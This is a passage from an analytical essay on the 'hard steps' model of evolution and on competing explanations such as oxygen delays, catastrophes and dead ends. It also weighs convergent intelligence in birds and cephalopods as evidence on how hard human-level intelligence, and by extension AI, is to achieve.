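| 12 | 0.4 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1% |

If intelligence required seven hard steps and arose within the window, the chance of it arising in the first 80 per cent, as ours did, is 0.8^7, or about 21 per cent. Hanson obtained the same figure, which Shulman and Bostrom use in setting a limit of fewer than eight hard steps. That is a fairly generous reading of the evidence, because an outcome with a 21 per cent chance is not very surprising. The usual 5 per cent threshold would allow up to 13 steps.

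The date is also only weak evidence for choosing between one hard step and a dozen. The probability density of finishing when we did is proportional to n × 0.8^n, which is highest for four and five steps and about half as high for one step or twelve. But the date is strong evidence against much larger numbers. Thirty steps make it about 44 times less probable than four do, and a hundred make it about 80 million times less probable.

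Ruling out a large number of hard steps helps the evolutionary argument about AI. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if a selection effect had hidden hundreds or thousands of lucky accelerations, it would also have pushed our arrival much closer to the end of the window. The pace we find in the fossil record therefore can't have depended on luck at every turn, and between a few hard steps, ordinary evolution must have been able to progress at roughly that speed.

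### How the estimates have moved

Carter first estimated n at one or two, because he thought that about half of the window remained. This surprised him. He had expected several dozen critical steps, because the fossil record seemed to show a new advance towards humans every hundred million years or so. One possible explanation was that the climate might fail much sooner than the Sun, which would allow more steps. He preferred the explanation that many of the apparent steps might have been unnecessary. The placenta looks like an important advance to a placental mammal, but Carter could see no obvious reason why egg-laying animals should not have founded a civilisation.

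Climate research then supported the first. In 1992, Ken Caldeira and James Kasting estimated that the brightening Sun would leave complex life only about another billion years, and estimates of n rose. Watson's *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* put n below ten, with four as the best guess. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) revised his figure to between four and eight. In 2017, David Waltham found that models with up to 12 steps were within a 95 per cent confidence interval.

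The estimate could fall again. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argues that complex life has a longer future, and that this would imply proportionally fewer hard steps. If 2 billion years remain, the best fit is about two steps, which Carter also thought more likely in that case. The estimate could also rise, since Shulman and Bostrom's billion years is an upper bound. If only 0.3 billion years remain, the best fit would be about 15.

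Some researchers have also tried to identify the hard steps in the fossil record. Hanson thought the record would fit steps about 0.3 billion years apart, and counted roughly seven to nine, including the origin of sex, the egg that let animals breed on land, and perhaps a capacity for language. He predicted the Earth would stay habitable for about another 0.3 billion years, well below most later estimates.

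Carter's 2007 list has six steps: the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria by 3.5 billion years ago, complex cells by 2.5 to 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction by 1.2 billion, large animals by 0.6 billion, and human civilisation. He would drop the first step if life began on Earth, where it seems to have appeared too quickly for its origin to count as hard. He would keep it if life began on Mars and arrived in meteorites, because life would then have had more time to begin.

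He thought that the roughly even spacing of these events supported the model. The average gaps should indeed be equal, but the gaps in any one history should vary a lot, as they do between random points on a line. From the photosynthesising bacteria to the end of the window, Carter's list has five gaps of at least 0.6 billion years each. If six hard steps fell at random in a window of 6 billion years, the chance of this would be

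(1 − 5 × 0.6/6)^6 = 1/64

The proposed steps are more evenly spaced than the model usually predicts. This is probably because people looking for evenly spaced steps choose well-separated events, so the match with the fossil record adds little to the evidence from the habitable time remaining after the last step.

### The last six million years

Shulman and Bostrom use the model to make a more specific claim, that at most one hard step has occurred in the roughly 6 million years since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. This holds up well. Suppose that there were five hard steps and that human intelligence, the last of them, has only just been completed. The other four then fall at random in the 4.4 billion years before it, and the chance that at least one of them falls in the last 6 million years is about

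4 × 0.006 / 4.4 ≈ 0.5%

Even with 12 hard steps, the figure would be only 1.5 per cent. The result depends mainly on how short the period is, so it holds for most plausible numbers of hard steps.

The limit weakens quickly over longer periods. Hanson thought that our ancestors had passed at most one hard step in the last hundred million years. With five steps in all, the chance of a second one in that time is about 9 per cent, and with nine steps it is 17 per cent. With five steps, the chance rises to about 42 per cent over the period since the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago. The timing is therefore very weak evidence about how many hard steps occurred over the whole history of complex brains.

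Even if there was at most one hard step, it could have been arbitrarily hard. Hard Intelligence could be true because of a single event in the human lineage after it split from the chimpanzees, and Shulman lists a hard step from chimpanzee-, crow- or octopus-level intelligence to ours as an open possibility. The abilities of Neanderthals make such an event less likely in the last half million years, but they don't bear on the five million or so before that. The timing is equally compatible with no hard step since the split from chimpanzees, if the last one came earlier and the rest followed easily.

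The calculation also assumes that attempts at a step could be repeated until one succeeded. Hanson distinguishes such trial-and-error steps from "discrete" ones, where a planet gets only one chance. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some kind of nervous system might evolve quickly on most planets and then occupy all the niches in which a different kind could have arisen. If only one early design in a billion can eventually support human-level intelligence, almost every planet reaches a dead end, but the histories of the exceptions show no unusual delay. They add that human engineers could conceivably run into similar dead ends, although people are better than evolution at abandoning a design and starting again.

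*Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, a later post on Hanson's blog, describes another way a recent step might have been very hard. Suppose an advance needs several parts to fit together, and evolution slowly adds to the menu of options for each part. Fossils would show steady progress in the parts, as they do over the past half billion years, while the right combination remained extremely improbable. A single step like this could be equivalent to many ordinary hard steps happening in parallel. It would also take proportionally longer on average, so it would probably have begun long before our common ancestor with chimpanzees. But it could have been completed after that ancestor, and it would count as only one step toward the limit on recent steps.

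### Estimating the difficulty of four transitions

Carter assumed that the steps were very slow and asked how many there were. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned the question round. They chose four transitions that our existence required and asked how slow each one was likely to be. The evidence leaves some of the dates uncertain, so they tried several combinations, including this one:

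| Event | Date (billion years ago) | Time since the previous event (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth becomes habitable | 4.2 | |
| Origin of life | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Complex cells | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Human intelligence | 0 | 1.2 |
| End of the window for complex life | 1.0 from now | 1.0 |

For any set of rates, the likelihood of these dates is the product of the densities λ e^(−λt) for the four waits, divided by the probability that all four transitions happen within the window. The division corrects for the selection effect, as truncation does for a single event. As the average waits grow without limit, the top of this fraction approaches the product of the rates. The bottom approaches the same product multiplied by L^n/n!, where L is the length of the window. The rates cancel, leaving

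n! / L^n

This is a constant above zero, so the dates can never rule out extremely slow transitions. The dates in the table are only weak evidence against such transitions, because the best-fitting waits make those dates only about twice as probable as endless waits do.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave the average wait for each transition a log-uniform prior from about five minutes (a very fast doubling time for bacteria) to 10^19 years. They then calculated how much probability remained on rates that would give an Earth-like planet a reasonable chance of completing all the transitions in time.

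| Transitions included | Chance above 1 in 100, before the evidence | Chance above 1 in 100, after the evidence | Chance above 1 in 10^12, after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life, complex cells and intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 6% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

When all four transitions are included, the probability is 98.6 per cent that an Earth-like planet has less than a 1 in 10^12 chance of producing intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that intelligent life is exceptionally rare and that we may be the only civilisation in the observable universe.

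The confidence of these figures comes from the prior, since the dates hardly distinguish slow transitions from extremely slow ones. The prior for each transition's average wait covers 24 orders of magnitude. The dates rule out most of the lower 14, because a transition that took hundreds of millions of years is unlikely to have an average wait of minutes or centuries. That leaves about ten orders of magnitude, from 10^9 to 10^19 years, and a transition is likely to finish in time only if its average wait is between 10^9 and 10^10 years. The probability that all four average waits are in that range is roughly 1 in 10^4, close to the 0.03 per cent in the table.

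A lower ceiling would therefore give a very different answer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that, with three transitions, the ceiling would have to drop to about 40 billion years for even 10 per cent of the probability to be on rates that give intelligence more than a 1 in 10 chance. They consider a ceiling that low unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about these transitions.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use protein folding to show how long a wait could be. A chain of 300 amino acids has more than 10^285 possible shapes, and a random search for a particular one would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold in seconds because evolution has favoured chains whose physics guides them to the right shape. Before life began, no evolution had provided such guidance, so the first steps towards life might have required an immense random search. They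 think complex cells and language could have posed similar problems.

The same example shows that such estimates can be badly wrong when there is a smooth path to the solution. Non-hard and Hard Intelligence differ on whether there was such a path to human intelligence. A prior that extends to 10^19 years makes very long searches quite probable from the start, and the dates provide little evidence either way, so the final percentages mostly reflect that initial uncertainty.

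### What would overturn the result

As with the origin of life, discovering that a transition had happened twice would make the biggest difference, because a second case would rule out extremely long waits, which a single case cannot do. Multicellular life is thought to have evolved independently more than 40 times, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues left it off their list, although Carter included large animals on his.

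Earlier dates would help much less. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that even evidence of complex cells 3 billion years ago would not rule out an average wait of more than 1,000 billion years. Evidence that life began within 5 million years of the Earth becoming habitable would show that the origin of life was not extremely rare, but intelligence could still be rare. When they allowed life to have begun at any point in the first 900 million years, and also allowed for uncertainty about complex cells, they found only a 16 per cent probability that the rates gave the origin of life and complex cells more than a 1 in 100 chance.

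Intelligence might evolve on another planet without the same transitions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if a much easier route existed, most civilisations would have taken it, and we should expect to find it in our own past. This argument is reasonable for anyone who already reasons as a random member of the class of civilisations, as the Self-Sampling Assumption recommends. But it does not rule out many alternative routes, each as hard as ours, which together could make intelligence more common than our route alone suggests.

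In this model, the chance of completing n hard steps also grows as the nth power of the time available. A typical red dwarf lasts about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as the Earth's window. A planet that stayed habitable for that long would be 40,000 times as likely as the Earth to produce intelligence if there were two hard steps, and more than a billion times as likely if there were four. Red dwarfs are also the most common stars, so if their planets were as suitable as ours, nearly all civilisations should orbit them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something, perhaps stellar flares, makes those planets at least 10,000 times less hospitable to complex life. If astronomers found them just as hospitable as ours, the fact that we orbit a yellow star would be hard to reconcile with several hard steps in our evolution.

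Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the Self-Indication Assumption would reverse their result, but they set it aside as poorly understood.

The remaining large assumption that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make is that each transition had a constant chance of happening once the previous one was complete. Rates might instead have changed with the environment, particularly with oxygen levels in the air. To test this, they ran a version in which the last two transitions could not begin until oxygen had risen. Fast rates became much more plausible, but more than 60 per cent of the probability was still on rates that gave intelligence less than a 1 in 10^12 chance of evolving. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, relaxes the related assumption that steps are permanent by adding catastrophes that can undo them.

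## Other explanations for the late arrival

Carter ruled out a short average wait for intelligence partly because he could think of no reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, but Earth scientists can think of several. For the first half of the Earth's history the air contained almost no oxygen, and the level did not settle near its present value until about 400 million years ago. If animals like us could not have lived here before then, we may not need improbable steps to explain our late arrival.

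Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a full alternative to the hard-steps model in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They propose that there were no hard steps. Instead, they suggest, changes in the Earth's surface made each major transition possible in turn, and each transition followed reasonably soon after it became possible. They present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

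### Waiting for oxygen

The argument rests on comparing how much oxygen each transition needed with reconstructions of the ancient atmosphere.

| Transition | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When the air first held that much |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001 to 0.4% | by about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | perhaps 0.1 to 1% | disputed, but after about 2.2 billion years ago |
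| Humans | 53 to 59% | reliably, about 0.4 billion years ago |
| Open fires, and so industry | about 88% | about 0.4 billion years ago |

The estimate of the minimum oxygen humans need comes from the highest settlements where people live long-term. The estimate for complex cells comes from the oxygen they needed to respire and make steroids. On these estimates, the air had too little oxygen for complex cells and animals during the first 52 per cent of the Earth's history, and too little for humans during the first 91 per cent.

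Life and photosynthesis both began without oxygen, so their dates need other explanations. Mills and colleagues suggest that life could not begin until oceans had formed and the worst meteorite impacts had ended. Photosynthesis may not have been possible until the seas cooled. The cyanobacteria that produce oxygen cannot grow above about 73°C, and some chemical evidence puts the early oceans above 70°C. But many climate modellers think those oceans were between 0 and 40°C. If they are right, something else, such as a shortage of dry land, would have to explain the delay.

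The case for animals is also uncertain, because nobody knows how much oxygen the first ones needed. In one experiment, clumps of yeast became much larger with no oxygen and with 72 per cent of today's level, but stayed close to their original size at 27 per cent. A little oxygen might therefore have kept bodies small. Yeast may be a poor guide, though, since the ancestors of animals probably had whip-like tails that could drive oxygen-rich water through a colony.

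The oxygen explanation can now be checked more directly for complex cells. Kay and colleagues dated the nucleus, the internal skeleton and the machinery for engulfing food to between 3.0 and 2.25 billion years ago, mostly before the air held lasting oxygen. The mitochondrion, which uses oxygen, came afterwards. Its date fits the idea of an oxygen window well, but much of the cell apparently evolved earlier. *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* offers a possible explanation, since mats of photosynthesising microbes could have supplied oxygen locally long before the atmosphere had much, in which case the global level was not the barrier. The dates may also change. *Eukaryogenesis*, a comment on the work of Kay and colleagues, objects that they inferred a great deal from a single type of analysis.

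A further difficulty is that the oxygen came from living things, so if photosynthesis was a hard step, waiting for oxygen was partly waiting for an improbable event. Mills and colleagues reply that photosynthesis may not have been improbable, and that once it existed, oxygen was bound to rise eventually. Estimates of how long this would take range from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions. Mills and colleagues accept that on a planet with a different mass or chemistry, oxygen might build up too late or never. If such environmental changes were unlikely even on a planet like ours, there would still be hard steps, but they would be geological and so no obstacle to a programmer.

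### Why a unique event may not be improbable

Proponents of hard steps usually look for transitions that happened only once. John Barrow and Frank Tipler made this a formal criterion in 1986. Mills and colleagues argue that a transition can look unique for two other reasons.

One explanation is that the other lineages have disappeared. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found in 2006 that supposedly unique innovations are significantly more likely than repeated ones to date from before 540 million years ago, as we would expect if other lineages with the same innovations had been lost over time. He also examined groups that had independently evolved the same innovation fairly recently, such as a tooth on the shell that some sea snails use to catch prey. Between half and three-quarters of those with a fossil record contain five species or fewer, and such small groups can easily die out.

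The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how an evolutionary event could wrongly appear unique. Plants and algae can photosynthesise because an ancestor took in a cyanobacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated that as a unique event. *Paulinella* gained photosynthesis in much the same way, from a different cyanobacterium, 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know that the event had happened twice.

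Finding only one origin of a transition might then be weak evidence that it happened only once. Suppose it happened five times, and each of the four lineages other than ours had a 10 per cent chance of leaving evidence we could recognise. The chance that all four left none is 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent. Finding only one origin would therefore favour a single occurrence over five by only about 1.5 to 1.

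The other reason is that the first lineage to succeed may prevent repeats. Bacteria evolved two main ways of living on light, one more efficient per unit of light and the other per unit of protein. Anthony Burnetti and William Ratcliff argue that neither can displace the other, but that each prevents newcomers of its own kind from becoming established. A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions in which it arose. Life probably began when the air had no oxygen, and by adding oxygen it made a second origin much harder. If humans prevented other species from evolving similar intelligence, that would be another case. Mills and colleagues add that even an industrial civilisation hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no traces that geologists could distinguish from natural ones.

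These are reasons not to infer improbability from uniqueness. They are not evidence that the origin of complex cells, say, actually happened twice.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He distinguishes four things that a planet might have to get through:

- An enabling step waits for conditions to change.
- A delay is a process that takes a roughly fixed time.
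- A "try-try" step is a random search with a constant chance of success, like Carter's hard steps.
- A "try-once" step puts the planet permanently into either the right state or the wrong one.

Mills and colleagues explain our history with enabling steps and delays. Hanson grants that any one of the known transitions might have happened that way, but thinks this account leaves three facts about the whole history unexplained.

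The major transitions are spread fairly evenly, which Mills and colleagues concede looks like a success for the hard-steps model. Their five leading candidates for hard steps are 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. As with Carter's list, though, the even spacing may only reflect how people chose the events.

Hanson puts more weight on the time that remains. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, which is close to the typical gap between transitions. Hard steps predict this match, and he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence without them, though it may be less remarkable than that. Suppose that without hard steps the time left is equally likely to have any order of magnitude from 10 million to 10 billion years. The chance of it falling within a factor of two of the average gap would then be about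 20 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent if there were five hard steps. On those assumptions, the match favours hard steps by only about 2.5 to 1.

The third fact is that the universe looks empty. Hanson estimates that civilisations visible from very far away appear about once per million galaxies. Mills and colleagues predict that detectable technology should be common on Earth-like planets of sufficient age. They point out that radio searches have covered very little of the range of possible signals, so the lack of detections so far is not very surprising. This is a fair explanation for the lack of signals, but it doesn't explain the absence of colonists, who could have crossed the galaxy in roughly 100 million years. Without hard steps in our past, most of the Great Filter would probably lie ahead of us, and Hanson criticises Mills and colleagues' paper for not exploring this.

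### Combining delays with hard steps

The two explanations are compatible. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the hard steps but adds periods after some of them during which the next one cannot happen. He allows about half a billion years between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the rise of oxygen, and at least a billion between the first complex cells and the environmental changes that their descendants helped to cause. If these periods add up to Δ, the average date of the last of n hard steps in a window of length T is

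(nT + Δ) / (n + 1)

Delays of 1.5 billion years lower the best fit from four hard steps to between two and three, if intelligence arrives after 80 per cent of a 5.7-billion-year window. Watson's preferred list of hard steps is photosynthesis, complex cells and human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom had already noted that built-in delays tighten the limit on the number of hard steps.

If every step before 400 million years ago was delayed only by the environment, the same formula gives a best fit of less than one hard step. This does not rule out one hard step, because a single hard step in the 1.5 billion years between 400 million years ago and the end of the window would happen as early as ours did about a quarter of the time.

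### Catastrophes that undo progress

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall modeled catastrophes that strike at an average rate μ and send life back to an earlier stage. They looked only at histories in which intelligence evolved before the window closed.

To see the effect, suppose that life has completed one hard step and is waiting for the next, and that a catastrophe would undo the first. The chance of getting through a wait of length s without a catastrophe is

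e^(−μs)

The next step is so slow that it is about equally likely to happen at any moment, so the wait in successful histories follows an exponential curve with an average of 1/μ, where μ is the rate of catastrophes. The spacing therefore depends on how often catastrophes strike, however hard the step is. A cluster of steps that looks too quick to have been hard could consist entirely of hard ones. The cluster affects the timing of the other steps roughly as a single step would, so Carter's method can undercount the hard steps.

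More complex life is probably easier to set back. Anything that kills all land vertebrates also kills all the large-brained ones, but many events could kill only the large-brained ones. In one version of the model, the risk triples at each of the last three steps. If the highest risk is 100 catastrophes per habitable window, which is one every 55 million years on Earth, the formula gives average waits of about 500, 165 and 55 million years. Intelligent observers would then see evolution speeding up towards the present, even if no catastrophe had occurred in their past, because slower histories are more likely to include one and so to produce no observers.

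This weakens the claim that at most one hard step has happened since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If only one species has a new ability, the ability disappears when that species dies out without descendants, and mammal species last only about a million years on average. If the human line faced a similar risk of extinction, several hard steps in 6 million years would not be surprising. The dates are not evidence that there were several, but they no longer rule it out. Shulman and Bostrom anticipated this problem in 2012 and thought that plausible rates of catastrophe would have a limited effect, because longer periods also give hard steps more chances to happen. However, they seem to have had disasters such as asteroid impacts in mind rather than the extinction of a single species.

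Catastrophes could also explain the delay without any hard steps. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević, 2009) uses this idea against Carter's argument. If events such as gamma-ray bursts used to disrupt life all over the galaxy and have since become rarer, intelligence could be easy to evolve and still be appearing only now.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall tested a model with five steps, each taking about a tenth of the habitable window on average, and a catastrophe rate that falls over time. The model fits Earth's history poorly. Gamma-ray bursts mainly threaten life on land and in shallow water, so life in the deep oceans should have advanced early, yet complex cells took more than a billion years to appear. The fossil record also shows no series of large-brained animals wiped out by catastrophes. And the timing would vary so much between planets that some civilisations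 should be hundreds of millions of years older than ours, but the model doesn't explain why we see no sign of them. If a lack of oxygen caused the delay instead, the objection about the oceans no longer applies, but the objection about older civilisations still does.

### Dead ends

Shulman and Bostrom's dead-end case, in which an inferior kind of nervous system arises first and takes all the niches, is an example of Hanson's try-once step. Suppose that good designs arise at rate g and bad ones at rate b, and that whichever comes first keeps the field permanently. The chance that the good design wins is

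g / (g + b)

The wait for the first design of either kind averages 1/(g + b), and its length is independent of which kind comes first. We therefore cannot infer the bad odds from the dates, whether or not environmental delays also occurred.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall found a similar effect when a hard step competes with a dead end, and suggest that the genetic code might be an example. Simpler codes may have been easier for early chemistry to produce but less able to support complex life. If catastrophes remove the dead ends often enough without undoing the hard steps, life gets more attempts and the usual even spacing returns.

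### Whether other planets would follow the same path

All these models treat the Earth as one of many planets on which similar evolutionary transitions could happen. Charles Lineweaver disputes this in an exchange of letters with Hanson in the journal Inference (2022). He thinks the calculations of Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues have no bearing on other planets unless there is a reason to expect the Earth's transitions to happen there.

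Hanson offers two ways of connecting them. The first uses the fact that the Earth produced a civilisation. If the chance of doing so varies from planet to planet, planets with higher chances will be over-represented among the successes. For a lognormal distribution with spread σ, the typical successful planet has a chance e^(σ²) times that of the typical planet. This factor is about 2.7 if σ is 1 and about 8,000 if σ is 3. The Earth's chance is probably close to that of other successful planets, so if it was low, the chance on an ordinary planet was probably even lower.

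His second argument starts from the fact that we see no other civilisation in our galaxy, which has about 200 billion stars. It assumes that a civilisation at our level has at least a one-in-a-million chance of becoming visible across its galaxy within 10 million years. Even if seeing none only shows that the expected number of visible civilisations is below 1,000, fewer than 1 star in 200 can have produced a civilisation like ours by 10 million years ago. A stricter limit of three, the usual one when a count is zero, gives about 1 in 70,000.

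Lineweaver replies that "advanced life" is not a real category, because on Earth it has only one member. He argues that any group broad enough to include aliens should also include our closest relatives, such as chimpanzees. He compares searching for human-like intelligence elsewhere to searching for Asian elephants. He also points out that no such intelligence evolved on continents that spent tens of millions of years without human ancestors.

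The elephant comparison seems unfair, because "species that can build a radio telescope" is a group defined by ability, not ancestry, like flying animals, which include birds, bats and insects. But several kinds of animal fly and only one known species does radio astronomy, so Lineweaver is right that we cannot assume evolution tends towards it. The isolated continents are evidence against intelligence evolving very quickly, though each was isolated for only a few tens of millions of years, which is too short to show that intelligence is hard to evolve.

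### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations differ more in what they predict for other planets than in how well they fit the Earth's dates.

| Explanation | Dates on a planet with observers | Oxygen in the air of other living planets | Civilisations at our level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard steps | spread evenly on average | rare, if photosynthesis was a hard step | extremely rare |
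| Environmental delays | each transition follows a change in conditions | common on older planets | common on planets old enough |
| Hard steps that catastrophes can undo | vulnerable steps come in clusters | rare, if photosynthesis was a hard step | extremely rare |
| Catastrophes without hard steps | safe steps early, vulnerable ones late | common | common, some far older than ours |
| A dead end in early nervous systems | no sign of difficulty | no effect | extremely rare |

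Astronomers may soon be able to use telescopes to test the predictions about oxygen. Watson expects them to find planets with air like the early Earth's if life begins easily, but almost certainly none with oxygen from photosynthesis. He suggests that finding such oxygen would arguably refute the hard-steps hypothesis. Oxygen can also form without life, so astronomers would want to see it alongside a gas such as methane, which oxygen would destroy unless something kept replacing it.

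Mills and colleagues want biologists to establish whether each supposedly unique transition in Earth's history really was unique, and if so, why. They also want researchers to work out what temperature, oxygen, nutrients and other conditions each transition needed, and when Earth first provided them. A transition that came long after its conditions were in place would count against their model.

### What this means for intelligence

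An environmental delay would remove most of the evidence that the late date seemed to give for intelligence being slow to evolve. When we treated the whole path from the first oceans to humans as one random wait, the date favoured an endless average wait over one of half a billion years by 630 to 1. But if the wait for intelligence could only begin 400 million years ago, and 900 million years remain, an average wait of half a billion years fits slightly better than an endless one, by about 1.3 to 1, and would produce intelligence in time on 93 per cent of such planets. Even against an average wait of 100 million years, the date would favour an endless one by only about 4 to 1.

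Carter's case against quick evolution therefore depends heavily on when intelligence could have started to evolve. If that had to wait for a suitable atmosphere, an engineer would not have to repeat the wait. The late date would then be no evidence that brains were hard to improve, and almost none that they were easy to improve, because the ratio is only 1.3 to 1.

Oxygen cannot explain the delay over the last 400 million years. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall note that animals have been large enough to carry human-sized brains for hundreds of millions of years. Watson counts human intelligence as an unlikely step because he sees no fundamental reason a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. The delay suggests that intelligence does not usually evolve within a few tens of millions of years of becoming possible. But a process that typically took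 a few hundred million years would produce a similar delay, and it would succeed on most planets like ours.

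## Intelligence in other lineages as evidence less exposed to selection

Our existence required each necessary step towards human intelligence to happen once among our own ancestors, but not to happen again in another lineage. When another lineage independently evolves a similar ability, which biologists call convergent evolution, that second case can show how easily the ability evolves in a way that our own case cannot.

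Shulman and Bostrom's echolocation example is simple because our ancestors did not need to echolocate, so finding echolocation on Earth is 100-to-1 evidence that it is common.

For abilities that our ancestors did need, such as flexible learning, we can leave out our own line and count the others. Let m be the average number of other lineages that evolve the ability independently on a planet like ours. On the Poisson model, the chance that at least one does so is

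1 − e^(−m)

The probability that at least one other lineage has the ability is 99.3 per cent if m is 5 and 1 per cent if m is 0.01, so finding at least one favours the higher rate by about 100 to 1. Finding at least two favours it by about 19,000 to 1. This is much stronger evidence than any of the dates provide, but only if the lineages evolved the ability independently.

### Clever animals and their distant ancestors

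The further back two lineages split, the more of their evolution was separate. The dates for octopuses and elephants in this table come from Shulman and Bostrom, the date for dolphins from Lineweaver's *Paleontological Tests* (2007) and the date for capuchins from Mussini's *Children of time* (2023).

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Examples of what they do |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | solve puzzles, unscrew jars, carry shells to use as shelters |
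| Crows and parrots | 300 to 320 million years ago | make tools, count, hide food and remember where |
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | recognise themselves in mirrors, use branches as fly swats |
| Dolphins and whales | about 85 million years ago | learn local traditions from one another, some involving tools |
| Capuchin monkeys | more than 36 million years ago | crack food open with stones |

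In the best-known experiment, a New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to get a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Nobody had trained her to do this, and many people took it as a flash of insight. In 2016, however, Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of this species often bend the twigs they use as tools. Betty may therefore have been applying an old habit to a new material, though few animals make hooks at all.

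Goffin's cockatoos in Indonesia make separate tools for wedging, piercing and scooping, and use them in sequence to reach the seeds of a fruit. Biologists had thought only primates used sets of tools in this way. Preston Foerder and colleagues hung fruit out of reach of a young elephant named Kandula, who eventually rolled a large cube underneath and stood on it. Cuttlefish, relatives of the octopus, will wait up to about two minutes for a food they prefer instead of eating something else at once.

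The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), says that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. This is a broad judgement about very different tests, but it suggests that intelligent brains can be built in more than one way.

### Whether birds and mammals evolved their circuits separately

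Mammals do much of their thinking with the neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. Birds have nothing that looks like it, and for the first half of the twentieth century anatomists assumed that bird behaviour was mostly reflex. In the 1960s, Harvey Karten traced the connections in pigeon brains and found that a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge has circuits much like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Decades later, Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the developing brain, which suggested that they had evolved separately.

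Whether the circuit evolved once or twice affects how much we can learn from crows. If it evolved once, in the lizard-like common ancestor of birds and mammals 320 million years ago, it could have been an extremely improbable development that both lineages later used. If it evolved twice, it can't have been very improbable for an animal with that ancestor's brain.

*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, *Science*, February 2025) compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three have a circuit in which one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, another combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. To see when each part of the circuit develops, the team injected chick embryos at different stages with a chemical that labels newly formed neurons. In the chick's dorsal ventricular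 ridge, the receiving neurons form first, whereas in the mouse cortex other neurons form before them. The bird circuit also grows from a region that in mammals mostly becomes the amygdala and areas that process smell.

The team then compared which genes were active in individual cells. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, were very similar in chicks and mice, but most excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, were not. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Bastienne Zaremba's group at Heidelberg University found the same contrast in a larger atlas of bird brain cells, except that excitatory neurons around the hippocampus had also changed little.

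Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits had evolved separately and converged. Their reasoning assumes that inherited structures keep the same pattern of development, which not every specialist accepts. In a third study, Nikolai Hecker and Niklas Kempynck found that chickens, mice and humans share some of the DNA that controls how these regions develop. Quanta Magazine asked several researchers whether Karten or Puelles had been right, and their answers were Puelles, mostly Karten, and both.

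The experiments are good evidence that evolution assembled similar circuits by different routes, using some inherited parts. They don't directly show that intelligence evolved twice, because chickens and mice are not especially clever and the circuits process sensory information. The case that crows evolved intelligence separately rests more on their ancestry. The common ancestor of birds and mammals had a very small brain for its size, so the large brains of crows and apes must have evolved after the two lineages split.

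### The dispute over humanoids

Biologists and astronomers were arguing about convergence long before these studies. In his 1964 article "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids", the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued that humans, like any species, were the product of a particular history. He reasoned that because an extinct species never evolves again on Earth, we should not expect humanoids elsewhere. Carl Sagan replied to this kind of argument in a 1995 debate with the biologist Ernst Mayr. Sagan said he was looking for anything that could build and operate a radio telescope, humanoid or not. He argued that there might be many routes to such a creature, each improbable, but with a substantial combined probability. He also thought that the fossil record showed a general trend towards intelligence, since it is better to be smart than stupid.

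Mayr answered that most life shows no such trend, since bacteria, fungi and plants never became intelligent. Among more than 28 major groups of animals, he counted only the one that includes the vertebrates and, doubtfully, the octopuses and their relatives. Within the vertebrates' group, he attributed high intelligence to only a small part of the primates. Sagan objected that bacteria and other single-celled organisms were our ancestors, so they did evolve intelligence. Lineweaver points out that Mayr meant the lineages that stayed single-celled after ours split from them, which did not evolve intelligence in the billions of years that followed.

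Mayr was right that intelligence is not a general tendency of life, but the evolutionary argument about AI doesn't require it to be, because the argument depends on the chance that a planet produces intelligence, not the chance that a given lineage does. If a planet had 1,000 suitable lineages, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of evolving intelligence, the chance that at least one would do so is 63 per cent.

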